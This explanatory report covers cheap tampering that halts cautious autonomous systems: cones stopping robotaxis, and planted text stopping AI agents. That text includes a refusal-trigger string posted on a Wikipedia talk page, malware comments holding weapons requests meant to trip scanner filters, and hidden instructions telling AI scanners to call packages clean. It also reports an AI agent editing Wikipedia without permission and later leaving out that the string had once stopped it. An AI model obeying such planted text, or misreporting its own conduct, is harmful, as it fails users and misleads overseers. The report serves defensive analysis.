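# Cheap environmental tampering as denial of service against cautious autonomous agents

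## How caution can be used to stop an agent

Driverless taxis and AI models that browse the web follow the same safety rule of stopping unless they can establish that continuing is safe and allowed. Anyone who can create doubt about this can therefore stop them, often for very little money. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports that Denver police suspect one man of using a Toyota, traffic cones and eggs in at least 30 attacks on Waymo's driverless taxis since September 2026. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) reports that a single comment on a Wikipedia talk page ended an AI agent's session every time its scheduled program fetched the page, and that the search for the cause took twelve hours.

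Nobody broke into anything in either case. Security engineers call this denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its users and doesn't require getting inside it. Availability is the share of the time, or of tasks, in which the system does its legitimate work. The systems here are agents, which perceive their surroundings and act in them without step-by-step human direction. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, distinguish AI agents from ordinary chatbots by this ability to act. A chatbot writes text for a person to read, while an agent also clicks, runs code, calls outside tools and changes stored files.

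The attacker uses a danger cue, which is anything the agent takes as a sign that going on may be unsafe or forbidden, such as a cone, a compliance notice or a dangerous topic in a document. The cue causes a needless stop, meaning a halt, a refusal or an abandoned task where going on would have been safe and permitted. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, gives an example of a needless stop. A vehicle detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A person elsewhere looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The stop was needless but reasonable given what the software could detect, so designers cannot simply program the vehicle to avoid such stops.

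### From perception to a halt

A vehicle and a web agent share little hardware or code, but both run the same loop. They observe their surroundings, assess the risk of the next step, and then continue, request help or stop.

In a self-driving car, software uses data from cameras and other sensors to identify objects and work out where the car is. The planner then decides whether to go on, stop, turn or change lanes, and a further layer turns that decision into an exact path. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examines how the planner can fail when the earlier steps have worked correctly. For instance, a planner may add a safety margin around each object and treat the lane as blocked if the remaining gap is too narrow for the car. The margin prevents scrapes, but it also means the planner will sometimes treat a passable lane as blocked.

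A vehicle in that position can request remote assistance from staff who answer its queries or suggest a path when it is uncertain, but who do not steer it. In another of SAE International's examples, a vehicle encounters unannounced roadworks, reports that it cannot get past, and then drives itself along a new path that a person provides. If help does not come or does not work, the vehicle stays where it is.

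An AI agent reads what the user's task requires, such as a web page, a file or a message from another agent, and then proposes an action. In many systems, a separate check called a guardrail allows or blocks that action. Some guardrails apply handwritten rules, some use a trained classifier to score the risk, and others use a second language model that reads the whole history of the task before deciding. Zhou and colleagues describe this last kind as the usual way of approving actions automatically in commercial coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. If the guardrail blocks an action, the agent halts or looks for another plan.

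The halt can also come from a refusal, in which an AI model or its safety filter declines to continue. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that with Claude models from version 4 onwards, a filter can cut off a reply partway through, and the program that requested it receives a stop code with no explanatory message. If the text that triggered the refusal stays in the conversation history, the program resends it with every later request and gets another refusal each time. Anthropic had patched the trigger Frichette describes, a test feature for developers, by May 2026. The wider term over-abstention covers any case in which an AI agent withholds an action it should have taken, with or without a refusal.

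A safety check sometimes crashes or runs out of time before giving an answer, so the designer has to choose in advance what happens then. A fail-open system allows the action, and a fail-closed system blocks it. Zhou and colleagues considered a hard limit on how long a guardrail may deliberate and concluded that it only moves the problem, because failing open lets unsafe actions through and failing closed turns legitimate users away.

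Outsiders can interfere with both software agents and driverless cars because these agents act on information that other people can change. The best-known software example is indirect prompt injection, in which someone tries to change what an AI agent does by placing text in material it will read. That person needs no access to the model or the user's instructions. The agent lacks reliable provenance, meaning knowledge of where a piece of information came from and how far to trust that source. Driverless cars have the same problem. A camera can detect a traffic cone, but the image does not show whether a road crew or a passer-by put it there.

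### Why designers make stopping the default

A wrong decision to continue can kill someone, which is far worse than the delay a wrong decision to stop usually causes. Companies also have a commercial reason to favor stopping. Wan and colleagues point out that one fatal crash can bring lawsuits, ruin a company's reputation and lead to the suspension or sale of the business, even if the driving system was not mainly at fault. Ziwen Wan says in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* that software can make a vehicle as conservative as possible "because a safety violation would be very serious". The group tested open-source driving systems, so the claim that commercial planners also favor caution is a hypothesis, though a plausible one given how often people have filmed commercial robotaxis standing still for no visible reason.

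Teaching the cars to take cones and signs less seriously would make them harder to prank but more dangerous to ride in, because most cones and closure signs are there for a good reason. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents in which its vehicles drove into closed highway construction zones, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

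Where a vehicle stops matters as much as whether it stops. A minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle should end up in when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, where a vehicle drives itself within set conditions without relying on a human driver to take over, the automated system must reach that state by itself. The right state depends on the fault and the road. In examples accompanying BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance, might halt on the spot.

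Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal that uses two conditions to judge whether a halt in a live traffic lane meets the standard for stopping. The attainable condition is the best stop the driving system can manage with its current limits. The expected condition is the best stop the vehicle and the road would permit if the driving system had no limits. When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions amount to stopping in the lane, because the car cannot go further. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, however, the software may no longer be able to check the way to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is then the best it can attain, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the car still rolls and the shoulder is free. The driving system has therefore failed, even if it did everything it could. According to the proposal,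 the standard would be meaningless without this distinction, because a system that can only ever stop in its own lane would always meet it.

The split helps in judging tampering. Suppose a harmless cone halts a robotaxi in a travel lane next to an open shoulder. Nothing about the vehicle or the road prevents it from pulling onto the shoulder, so it has fallen short of the expected condition. An operator who logs that the vehicle "reached a safe state" has applied the easier of the two tests.

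Software agents can end up worse off, with no orderly stopping state. In the Wikipedia case, the session ended without returning an error, so from the outside it looked like any other scheduled task that had failed.

### Who pays for a stop

The cue takes little money or effort to plant. A traffic cone is cheap and reusable, and anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page. Whoever plants the cue doesn't have to stay, because the cone works until someone removes it, and the talk-page comment worked on every scheduled visit until someone found it.

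A stop costs the operator much more than the tampering costs the attacker, and it also affects passengers and other drivers. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that were not blocking its road. The car called for remote assistance twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew had to drive out. The operator had to pay for both remote and roadside staff, the passenger lost time, and other drivers had to pull into the oncoming lane to get around the car. Nobody outside the company knows for certain what went wrong, but the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner.

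Stopping an agent can endanger bystanders as well as delay them. KQED reported that San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 occasions in the six months up to the summer of 2023 when self-driving cars interfered with rescue operations. The count does not measure tampering, and it includes cars that drove over fire hoses or through emergency tape. It also includes cars that blocked firehouse driveways, which can delay a fire crew whether a prank or a software fault stopped the car.

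In software, too, an attack can affect more than its direct target. Zhou and colleagues found that a single document that keeps a guardrail busy can delay every agent that shares it. Frichette warns that when an application stores conversations and replays them, one bad entry can break every later request until a person steps in.

Designers may still have set the right balance despite these costs, because many needless stops may together cost less than one crash. Whether they do has to be calculated. But because tampering costs the attacker less than it costs the operator, the operator cannot count on the attacker running out of money or patience first.

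### What falls outside the subject

Physically blocking a road, by contrast, does not exploit excessive caution. San Francisco activists have blockaded the private buses that carry Google's employees to work, a tactic that works whether or not a bus is automated. Wan and colleagues likewise do not treat stopping as a flaw when someone puts an obstacle directly in a vehicle's way, because the planner is right to stop.

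Flooding a service with requests is also denial of service, but it uses up capacity without affecting the agent's judgement. In a San Francisco prank that Bedigan (2025) dates to July 2025, 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at once, and the cars went there as requested. Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* that the company disabled rides until the next morning.

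Hijacking, by contrast, is an attempt to make an agent do something its user never asked for. For eleven days in April 2026, *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) served web pages with text, invisible to human visitors, that told AI agents to contact a particular address and identify themselves. The test was harmless, but the same technique could direct an agent to do damage.

Some stalls are accidental. In the ten-minute video, for example, nobody had set out the cones to trap the Waymo. Such stalls are likely to remain common while fleets grow. Waymo is now deploying in 15 US cities, and its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

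In practice, one incident can combine these categories. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the Denver man first pulling the Toyota in front of the robotaxi, which would stop any driver, and then using cones to keep the robotaxi there. The first act is blocking and the second exploits caution. The eggs do neither, but they complicate estimates of the harm, because Waymo's cleaning bill of up to $2,000 comes from the eggs, and neither report quantifies the driving time lost to the cones.

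People who exploit a robotaxi's caution do not always want to disable it. In October 2025 a San Francisco resident put out cones with a sign that asked human drivers to move them, drive in and put them back. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* adds that the resident's complaints to the city had apparently gone unanswered. The cones were a danger cue because they were meant to keep out Waymos but not human drivers, yet the resident wanted only a quiet street. The activists who immobilised robotaxis with cones in 2023 wanted the vehicles off the city's streets altogether.

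The hardest distinction for an operator to make is between malice and accident, because the first evidence is often identical, such as a stationary car or an unfinished task. Wan and colleagues accept that the behaviour they study also arises naturally, and they reserve the security label for cases that an outsider can trigger at will, and therefore more often and at a chosen moment. That definition is sensible for researchers, who know what they put in front of the planner, but an operator has to record the stop first and find the cause later. California now requires some of that record in its 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles, which expand the reporting of vehicle immobilizations, system failures and hard braking, and set standards for remote staff, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The rules also let the state limit the size of a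 company's fleet or the places where it drives when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

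## Robotaxis stopped by cones and other cheap means

### The San Francisco coning campaign of 2023

In 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group of anti-car activists, put traffic cones on driverless taxis in San Francisco. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, ran most of these taxis. In an NPR report carried by KQED, two masked people ran up to a car, put a cone on it, made sure that nobody was inside and left on e-bikes. The car's side lights began to flash orange and it stayed where it was. NPR attributed dozens of such stops to the group over a few months. The activists expected each car to stay there until somebody removed the cone, but nobody published how long that took or who usually did it.

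The group timed its protest to a California Public Utilities Commission vote on whether both companies could carry paying passengers around the clock. Ahead of a meeting planned for 13 July, the group announced a "Week of Cone" and urged residents to attend and object. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, lists the group's main complaints: the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and put the city under surveillance. An organiser told NPR that the group also found it funny that a common cone could disable billions of dollars of investment.

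Some of the objections had little to do with automation, and better driving software would not have resolved them. The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* reports that the group also complained about the emissions from making batteries and the particles that tyres shed, wanted California to spend the money on trains, and believed that "all cars are bad".

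Both companies criticized the campaign, but neither replied when NPR asked why a cone could disable their cars. Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little effect on its fleet, and that deliberate obstruction could cause congestion and got in the way of its free rides for late-night workers. Waymo told The Drive that the group misunderstood how its cars operate, but did not explain what the group had wrong. Waymo also called the coning vandalism and promised to report interference to the police.

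Cruise's claim is believable if it refers to the fleet as a whole. The company told NPR that it ran about 300 cars in the city at night. If activists coned 60 of them and each lost a full hour, the fleet would lose 60 car-hours, which is 12 minutes of operation for 300 cars. But nearly all of the disruption would fall on the streets where the cars were stopped and on whoever was waiting behind them.

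Despite the campaign, the commission approved the expansion in August by three votes to one, and members of the group kept coning cars at night. Soon afterwards, California's Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet, but it did so because a Cruise car had collided with a fire truck.

### Santa Monica's charging lots

The longest-running dispute began in November 2024, when Waymo moved into two charging lots beside apartment buildings in Santa Monica, near Los Angeles. The cars came and went all night and beeped when they reversed. The Samohi, a high-school newspaper that interviewed residents and the city's lawyer, reports more than 300 vehicles a day, while Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica orders Waymo to halt overnight operations at charging facilities* cites estimates of 200 an hour.

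In early 2025 a resident known as "Stacker One" started holding up the cars so that they queued behind one another, which neighbours came to call stacking. He told The Samohi that he would stand in front of a car or walk slowly ahead of it, and that he wanted to do anything that might make Waymo stop operating. He said the cars were "programmed pretty well to not run you over". This is ordinary obstruction, since any driver should stop for a person in an alley. But cones also appeared in the alleys leading to the lots, and the Santa Monica Daily Press reported that they confused the cars and forced them to stop. When residents blocked one car at an entrance, the cars behind it had to stop as well.

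Staff at the lots had to clear the way themselves. One resident described a worker moving a neighbour's cones, the neighbour putting them back, and the two getting into a scuffle. Waymo called the police on residents six times, according to Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. The Independent's *Waymo sues Santa Monica for trying to stop it charging driverless cars* adds that the police made no arrests and that Waymo sought a temporary restraining order against one resident but failed to get it.

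The city has sued Waymo over noise, lights and traffic, and the two disagree about whether the stacking was a response to these problems or a cause of them. Waymo argues that stacking caused much of the congestion and noise in the complaints, and it points to a residents' group chat called the "stacking committee". The city's lawyer says there is no evidence for this and that Waymo has misrepresented the messages. The Samohi reports that many residents who gave statements for the city had belonged to the chat, but that there is reliable proof of stacking against only one of them.

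Waymo's argument is somewhat plausible. One of the city's own witnesses said that the cars beep when they have to back away from an obstruction, so blocking them could well have made the nights louder. It's less clear whether the stacking or the complaints came first. Stacker One says he started in late January because the city had done nothing about the lots, but Palisades News dates the first complaints to February. Neither account says how many stacking incidents there were or how long each one delayed the cars, so nobody can tell how much of the noise the residents caused.

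As of mid-August 2026, the lots were open all night. On 27 July, a trial court had ordered a halt to overnight operations, but an appeal court suspended that order while it considered Waymo's request for a longer stay, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal Temporarily Stays Waymo Injunction* (2026).

### San Francisco again, in 2025

Coning had not died out in San Francisco either, two years after the campaign. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) alleges that on the morning of 4 July 2025 a man dived onto the hood of a Waymo and put a cone on the vehicle. Prosecutors charged him over this and three later incidents, in which they say he damaged tyres, a mirror, a sensor and a windshield. The July incident doesn't show whether the cone disabled the car, because a car with a man on its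 hood should stop anyway.

By contrast, the 50-car prank in the same month tied up far more cars without exploiting their caution. Riley Walz, a software engineer, organised it. He said that nobody got into the cars, which left after about ten minutes and charged a $5 no-show fee (Bedigan, 2025, *Road to nowhere*). If all 50 people paid, the prank cost them $250 in total. Waymo suspended rides within two blocks overnight.

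No single booking looked suspicious. The wait had a time limit, unlike a stop caused by a cone, so the cars left without anyone's help. Waymo's remedy left everyone else within the two blocks without service for the night, but Walz thought the company had handled it well and compared the crowd to the end of a big concert. The timings given here are his. When Hong asked about the prank a year later, neither Waymo nor the Department of Motor Vehicles responded.

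In October 2025, a resident set out cones and a sign to keep cars out of a dead end off Lake Street, in San Francisco's Richmond District, whereas the other cases involved holding cars in place. According to Slashdot's summary of reporting by the local news site SFGATE, the sign banned Waymos from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. and included a complaint that up to seven an hour were driving in and then reversing out with flashing lights and loud warning sounds. The resident had complained to the city, made several requests to Waymo, and spoken to its engineers.

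CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street* describes an earlier case of the same pattern in the district, on 15th Avenue, when Waymo's cars still carried human drivers. Residents said that cars arrived as often as every five minutes, made a multi-point turn and left.

It isn't clear that the cones turned back any cars. By the time SFGATE reported on the sign, Waymo had stopped offering pick-ups and drop-offs on the street, and SFGATE could not establish whether the sign, the cones or a routine route update was the reason. A route change would be the best outcome of any of these cases, because it removes the reason for the cones without making the cars less careful around them. Presumably Waymo could also have made the change easily when the resident first complained.

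### Denver, autumn 2026

Waymo began limited service in Denver in September 2026, covering 60 square miles, and the attacks started the same month. Waymo counts about 30 incidents. According to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which quotes a newspaper report at length, a company investigator took seven of them to the police, whose report links all seven to one man. For the rest, the public has only the company's word. Waymo's cars have cameras all over them, so the company is well placed to count incidents, but it also wants the authorities to act.

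Waymo had to take the cars out of service to clean them, but found no permanent damage. Tangermann reports seven eggings in October alone and puts the total cost of the incidents at roughly $2,000, or a little under $300 each if that sum covers only October. Stumpf gives no month for the cleaning bill. If it covers all 30 incidents, the average is below $70. Neither account includes lost fares, which could easily exceed the cleaning cost.

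The incidents ended when the man drove away. None of these accounts reports how long a stop lasted, whether passengers were aboard, or who cleared the cones so that the car could leave. Those facts would be the most useful to a fleet operator, particularly whether remote staff could free a car once the man had gone or someone had to drive out each time.

His motive is also unknown. The Toyota is registered to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a rival ride service, and Tangermann guesses from this that the man may resent the competition. As of 3 December, the police had photographs and video of the man, but nobody had publicly identified him, and prosecutors had not charged anyone.

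### Why a cone works

Journalists have offered two explanations for why cones stop robotaxis. The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon*, written during the 2023 campaign, says that a cone on the car keeps the roof-mounted cameras and lidar from working properly. The other explanation is that the software interprets a cone as marking a closed area, which the car won't enter. Tangermann's article on Denver gives both, first explaining that Waymo programs its cars to treat cones as no-go zones and later attributing the same man's success to obstructed cameras.

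The two explanations probably apply to different acts. A cone on a car could block part of a sensor's view, but a cone on the road generally can't, because most of the car's other sensors see past it. The alley cones in Santa Monica and the cones around the cars in Denver therefore fit the closed-area explanation much better, as does the research by Wan and colleagues on over-cautious planners in open-source software.

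An operator needs to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. A car with a blocked sensor should stop, since it can no longer check that the way is clear, and the only good remedy is to remove the object quickly. If the car has classified a cone as a lane closure, its sensors still work. Remote assistance might get it moving again, or engineers could improve how the planner determines whether a cone closes a lane.

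The behaviour shows little sign of having changed since 2023. Waymo's reported comments on Denver address vandalism and its cost but leave the cause open, as its 2023 comments did. Cones in the road were still stopping Waymo's cars in 2025, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press, and the Denver police report describes them as a way of keeping the cars in place in 2026. It is less certain whether a cone on the car itself still has the effect it had in 2023, because the only later case among these is the one with a man on the hood. The construction-zone recall of June 2026 also showed that Waymos do not stop for every cone. Waymo's engineers may have reduced the problem a good deal without saying so, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

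### What nobody has counted

No public body has published a count of attempts to stop robotaxis by tampering. San Francisco's figures cover robotaxis that got in the way of fire crews, buses and trains for any reason. The city's fire chief told the Washington Post in July 2023 that the department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, as Taylor reports, and the city's transit system had 12 reported incidents between September 2022 and March 2023. Safe Street Rebel kept its own catalogue of hundreds of near misses and blunders that did not involve cones.

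New reporting rules would help, but attempts to introduce them have had mixed success. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed to advance, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). California's new rules on reporting immobilised vehicles should eventually show how often cars get stuck there, but not how often people cause it unless companies also record what stopped the car.

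The published cases are nearly all successes, because when a car drives around a cone there is no stalled taxi to film and no reason to write about it. They therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a cone is to stop a car. Successes are also reported selectively. The October 2025 sign became news after 1,400 people upvoted a photograph of it on Reddit, and the Denver story involved a man throwing eggs. A cone that held a car for four minutes on a quiet street would interest almost nobody, although such stops may be much more common.

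Figures for how long the cars stayed stopped are almost as scarce. Walz's ten minutes is the only one for any of the deliberate cases here, and it comes from the one that involved no tampering. The accidental stalls of 2026 are better documented, though still mostly by bystanders. In May a woman posted a video of two Waymos, apparently not tampered with, stopped in front of her at a traffic light. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that she waited 50 minutes, sat through ten green lights and finally called 911. Ten greens in 50 minutes would mean one every five minutes, which is slow for a traffic signal, so at least one of those numbers is probably rough.

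Accidental stops have also had worse consequences than any recorded deliberate ones. City leaders in Austin said that Waymos obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026, according to SFist. OECD's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Cause Community Disruption and Service Failure in California* (2025) records that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled Waymo's fleet there and caused gridlock. Cruise had a similar failure about a year before the coning campaign, when a group of its cars got stuck together and blocked traffic for hours until human drivers came to move them. Tampering has so far stopped cars one at a time or in short queues, but faults and power cuts can stop dozens at once, so an operator would be right to spend money on recovering from those first.

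Known cases of tampering are very few relative to the distance these cars drive. Stumpf reports that Waymo's fleet has covered more than 270 million miles without a driver and adds about 4 million a week. At that rate, the whole fleet would have driven about 40 million miles during the ten weeks of the Denver attacks, or more than a million for each of the 30 incidents. But this understates the problem, because one man in one city caused all 30 incidents and most of the miles were driven elsewhere. A rate based on Denver's mileage alone would be much higher, and probably more useful to a company about to open in a new city, where one determined person can target a small fleet night after night.

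## Pages and files that have stopped AI agents

Text that stops an AI agent can sit on a web page or in a file for months and stop every susceptible agent that reads it, whereas someone who wants to stop a robotaxi has to go to the car. Such text works in one of three ways, and an operator has to know which, because the fixes are very different.

Some text triggers the provider's safety filter, which is software separate from the model that checks the model's input and output. If a passage resembles a request for help with a weapon, for example, the filter cuts off the reply, even if the model has recognised the passage as a decoy.

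Other text contains false warnings, such as a claim that the agent's next step would break the law or damage the user's data. In these cases the model itself decides to abandon the task, rather than being stopped by a filter. The evidence on false warnings comes mostly from controlled tests rather than from incidents.

The crudest text orders the agent to quit. An agent that complies is too obedient rather than too cautious, and it would probably follow other orders on the page too. Only false warnings and text that trips the filter exploit caution. Developers can train a model to ignore orders in the material it reads, which should help a good deal, but this would not affect the filter, which reacts to the subject of a passage whether or not the model obeys it.

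### Anthropic's refusal test string

The best-documented filter trigger is a string of characters with no dangerous content. Anthropic used to include it in Claude's developer documentation so that developers could test how their applications handled a refusal. When a refusal cuts off a reply midway, the application has to discard the partial text and tell the user something sensible. Frichette points out that developers could use the string to test this without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules.

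*The Refusal String Attack* compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag so that people can test their scanners. A scanner that finds the EICAR file reports it and carries on, but Claude stopped when it encountered the string. The filter also didn't distinguish between a developer's test and a web page that Claude happened to fetch.

Lizzie Moratti, a security researcher who posts as morattisec, warned early on that the string could stop Claude from analysing a malicious program or break tools that collect web pages and pass them to Claude. Apparently, even giving Claude a link to the documentation page and asking what it was could trigger a refusal.

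In February 2026 the string spread among people who wanted to keep Claude away from their websites and code. On 13 February cerement, who runs a personal site, wrote that it had circulated a couple of days earlier, and knew of no useful equivalent for other companies' models. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of a blog to reduce AI-generated spam. Aphyr showed that Claude's filter would pause a chat about a page containing the string, but did not show that the spam declined. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work. One reader complained that publicity would ruin the trick. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted it kept secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation.

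A single copy of the string could keep causing refusals, because programs typically resend the conversation history with every request. If an agent reads 20 pages in a row and the twelfth contains the string, the request that includes that page gets a refusal, and so does every request after it. The agent never reads the remaining eight pages, even if they are harmless. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused part of the conversation before continuing.

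A patch had disabled the string by May 2026, but Frichette does not explain it or give its exact date. The current version of Anthropic's guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, no longer offers a test string, which is consistent with the patch. The patch dealt with only one trigger and left the filter in place. The guide still warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals until the developer resets it. Refusals now include a category and a short explanation, which would have been very useful to the operator of one agent in March.

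### The Wikipedia talk page

That agent was TomWikiAssist, which began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised its writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March, and that the agent then said it was an AI agent running on Claude. Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write articles from scratch. An editor posted the refusal string, the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

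The search for the cause took twelve hours, partly because the first clue was misleading. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's own blog, explains that the logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. The operator therefore began by taking away the agent's Wikipedia task. This did not help, presumably because the string was already in the agent's stored context from earlier runs. The problem was fixed by clearing that context and changing the code to replace the string before the model saw it.

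When an editor tried the string again several days later, nothing happened. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) states that the string "doesn't affect my responses" but doesn't mention that it once did. The Wikipedian gives a better explanation. An editor searched the public record of code changes and found that the operator had altered the program between the two attempts.

An AI agent's account of its own breakdown is weak evidence, and The Wikipedian had not heard back from the person believed to be the operator. Still, the outside account and the blog agree that the string stopped the agent until somebody changed the code.

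The case is an awkward example of a needless stop, because the agent had no permission to edit Wikipedia, and TomWikiAssist calls the block fair. But blocking the account only kept the agent from editing Wikipedia. The string ended its sessions, whatever else they were for, and kept ending them after the operator had removed the Wikipedia task. Someone who thinks the editors were entitled to turn the agent away could still reasonably object to the use of the string.

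### Malware that makes scanners refuse

By June 2026 some malware developers were using the same weakness to get past AI scanners. Text about nuclear and biological weapons can also trigger a filter, so they didn't need a special string.

Programmers build much of their software from packages that strangers publish in public libraries, and many now ask an AI model to check a package before they trust it. The Hades malware spreads through such packages and steals passwords and access keys from developers' computers. The security company Socket first found it in 19 bioinformatics packages on PyPI, the main public library for Python, according to SC Media. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* puts the wider campaign at an estimated 37 Python and 106 JavaScript packages.

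Some of the JavaScript files contain a long comment, which a computer skips when it runs the program but an AI scanner reads. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis that describes the comment as a mixture of fake system instructions and material that violates AI companies' policies. The instructions ask for help with weapons, which is meant to trigger the safety filter and end the scan before it reaches the malicious code.

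David Cohen (2026), a researcher at the security company JFrog, tested this on a file from the same family of malware in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. Cohen gave the file to several models through chat windows, APIs and a coding agent, and on a local computer. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setup. Google's Gemini blocked it through the API but identified the malware in the chat window. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

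In the blocked cases, Cohen could watch the model point out the suspicious code and even the planted text as it wrote its reply, until the filter deleted the half-finished analysis and replaced it with a refusal. The quality of the models therefore does not explain these results. The test was informal, with no stated number of runs, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters. But it shows that the filter was at fault, which a larger test of refusal rates alone would not have shown.

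Spies as well as thieves have used this trick. ESET, a Slovak security company, found it in a script from the opening phase of an attack on a Ukrainian target by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The script was meant to install a program that downloads more malware, and it contained a comment asking for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The group's recent attacks also checked whether well-known analysis tools were running on the target's computer, so ESET infers that the group now expects its targets to use AI in their defences. The group usually attacks transport and energy companies, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

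A related trick is meant to produce a wrong answer instead of no answer. ESET mentions a file that the security company StepSecurity found in the broader Hades campaign, containing instructions for any AI model to report the package as clean. This kind of hijacking would fail against a model that ignores embedded instructions. GuardBreaker could still stop that model if the comment triggered the model provider's filter.

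Nobody has published a success rate for any of these attacks. Researchers found the text in real malware, and a filter reacted to it in a few tests, but they have not reported a victim who installed something harmful because a scanner refused to check it. Tom's Hardware describes one user whose chat was paused after they asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan a Hades file. It calls this "by no means scientific" and does not expect the trick to be widely effective.

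Older detection methods still worked. The analysis in Schneier lists several that the comment doesn't affect, including matching known patterns, parsing the code's structure and watching how a program behaves. Cohen notes that the JFrog sample could be identified without AI because it started a script during installation, even though it was presented as a package that should contain only type definitions, which describe data and have nothing to run. These methods also have limits. For example, Hades reportedly deletes itself if it detects a sandbox, the isolated environment in which analysts run suspicious programs.

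### Refusals as blind spots

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, argues that aggressive refusals create blind spots. An attacker can keep a model from finishing its analysis by planting text on any subject that triggers its filter, so a company that widens the filter to prevent misuse also gives attackers more subjects to use. Cohen similarly argues that a year spent making a model more cautious can give someone "a more reliable off switch". Refusals can also obstruct defenders when nobody has planted anything, because analysing an attack requires much of the same vocabulary as carrying one out.

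The filter, however, is there to stop people from getting help with weapons, and one person who got that help could do far more harm than a missed piece of malware. If the filter made exceptions for anything resembling a decoy, people could disguise real requests as decoys. Even Cohen thinks refusing is usually right in a chat window, where anybody could be asking.

When a model refuses to analyze a file, the malware gets through only if the scanning system treats the missing answer as a clean result, which is a fail-open design. ESET recommends that missing output trigger further checks and that no single model be able to declare code safe. Cohen goes further and counts the planted text itself as evidence, so the comment would draw attention to the file it was meant to protect. This seems right, since a software package has little legitimate reason to contain a request for help with a bomb.

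Scott-Railton's argument is therefore strongest where nobody has planned for refusals. In the tests so far, the chatbots that failed either refused or paused the chat. Neither response looks much like approval, so the tests don't bear out the concern in Tom's Hardware that a developer who casually asks a chatbot whether a package is safe will be told that it is. An automated scanner that checks thousands of packages and silently drops the ones it cannot assess is a greater danger, because no person sees the refusal. Companies can fix such scanners themselves, without waiting for AI providers to loosen their filters. They can do less about a filter that keeps refusing legitimate security work, which is a problem to raise with the provider.

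### How much of this text is on the web

The incidents do not show how common such text is. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count so far, although it covers prompt injection in general. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (websites and servers). They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injection, and they then reviewed the 31,206 matches to remove tutorials and news articles that only discuss it.

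About 15,400 injections remained, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers had searched specifically for injections, so Common Crawl gives a better idea of how rare injections are. It contained 9,676 affected pages, about one in 124,000. Just 54 text templates account for 95% of all cases.

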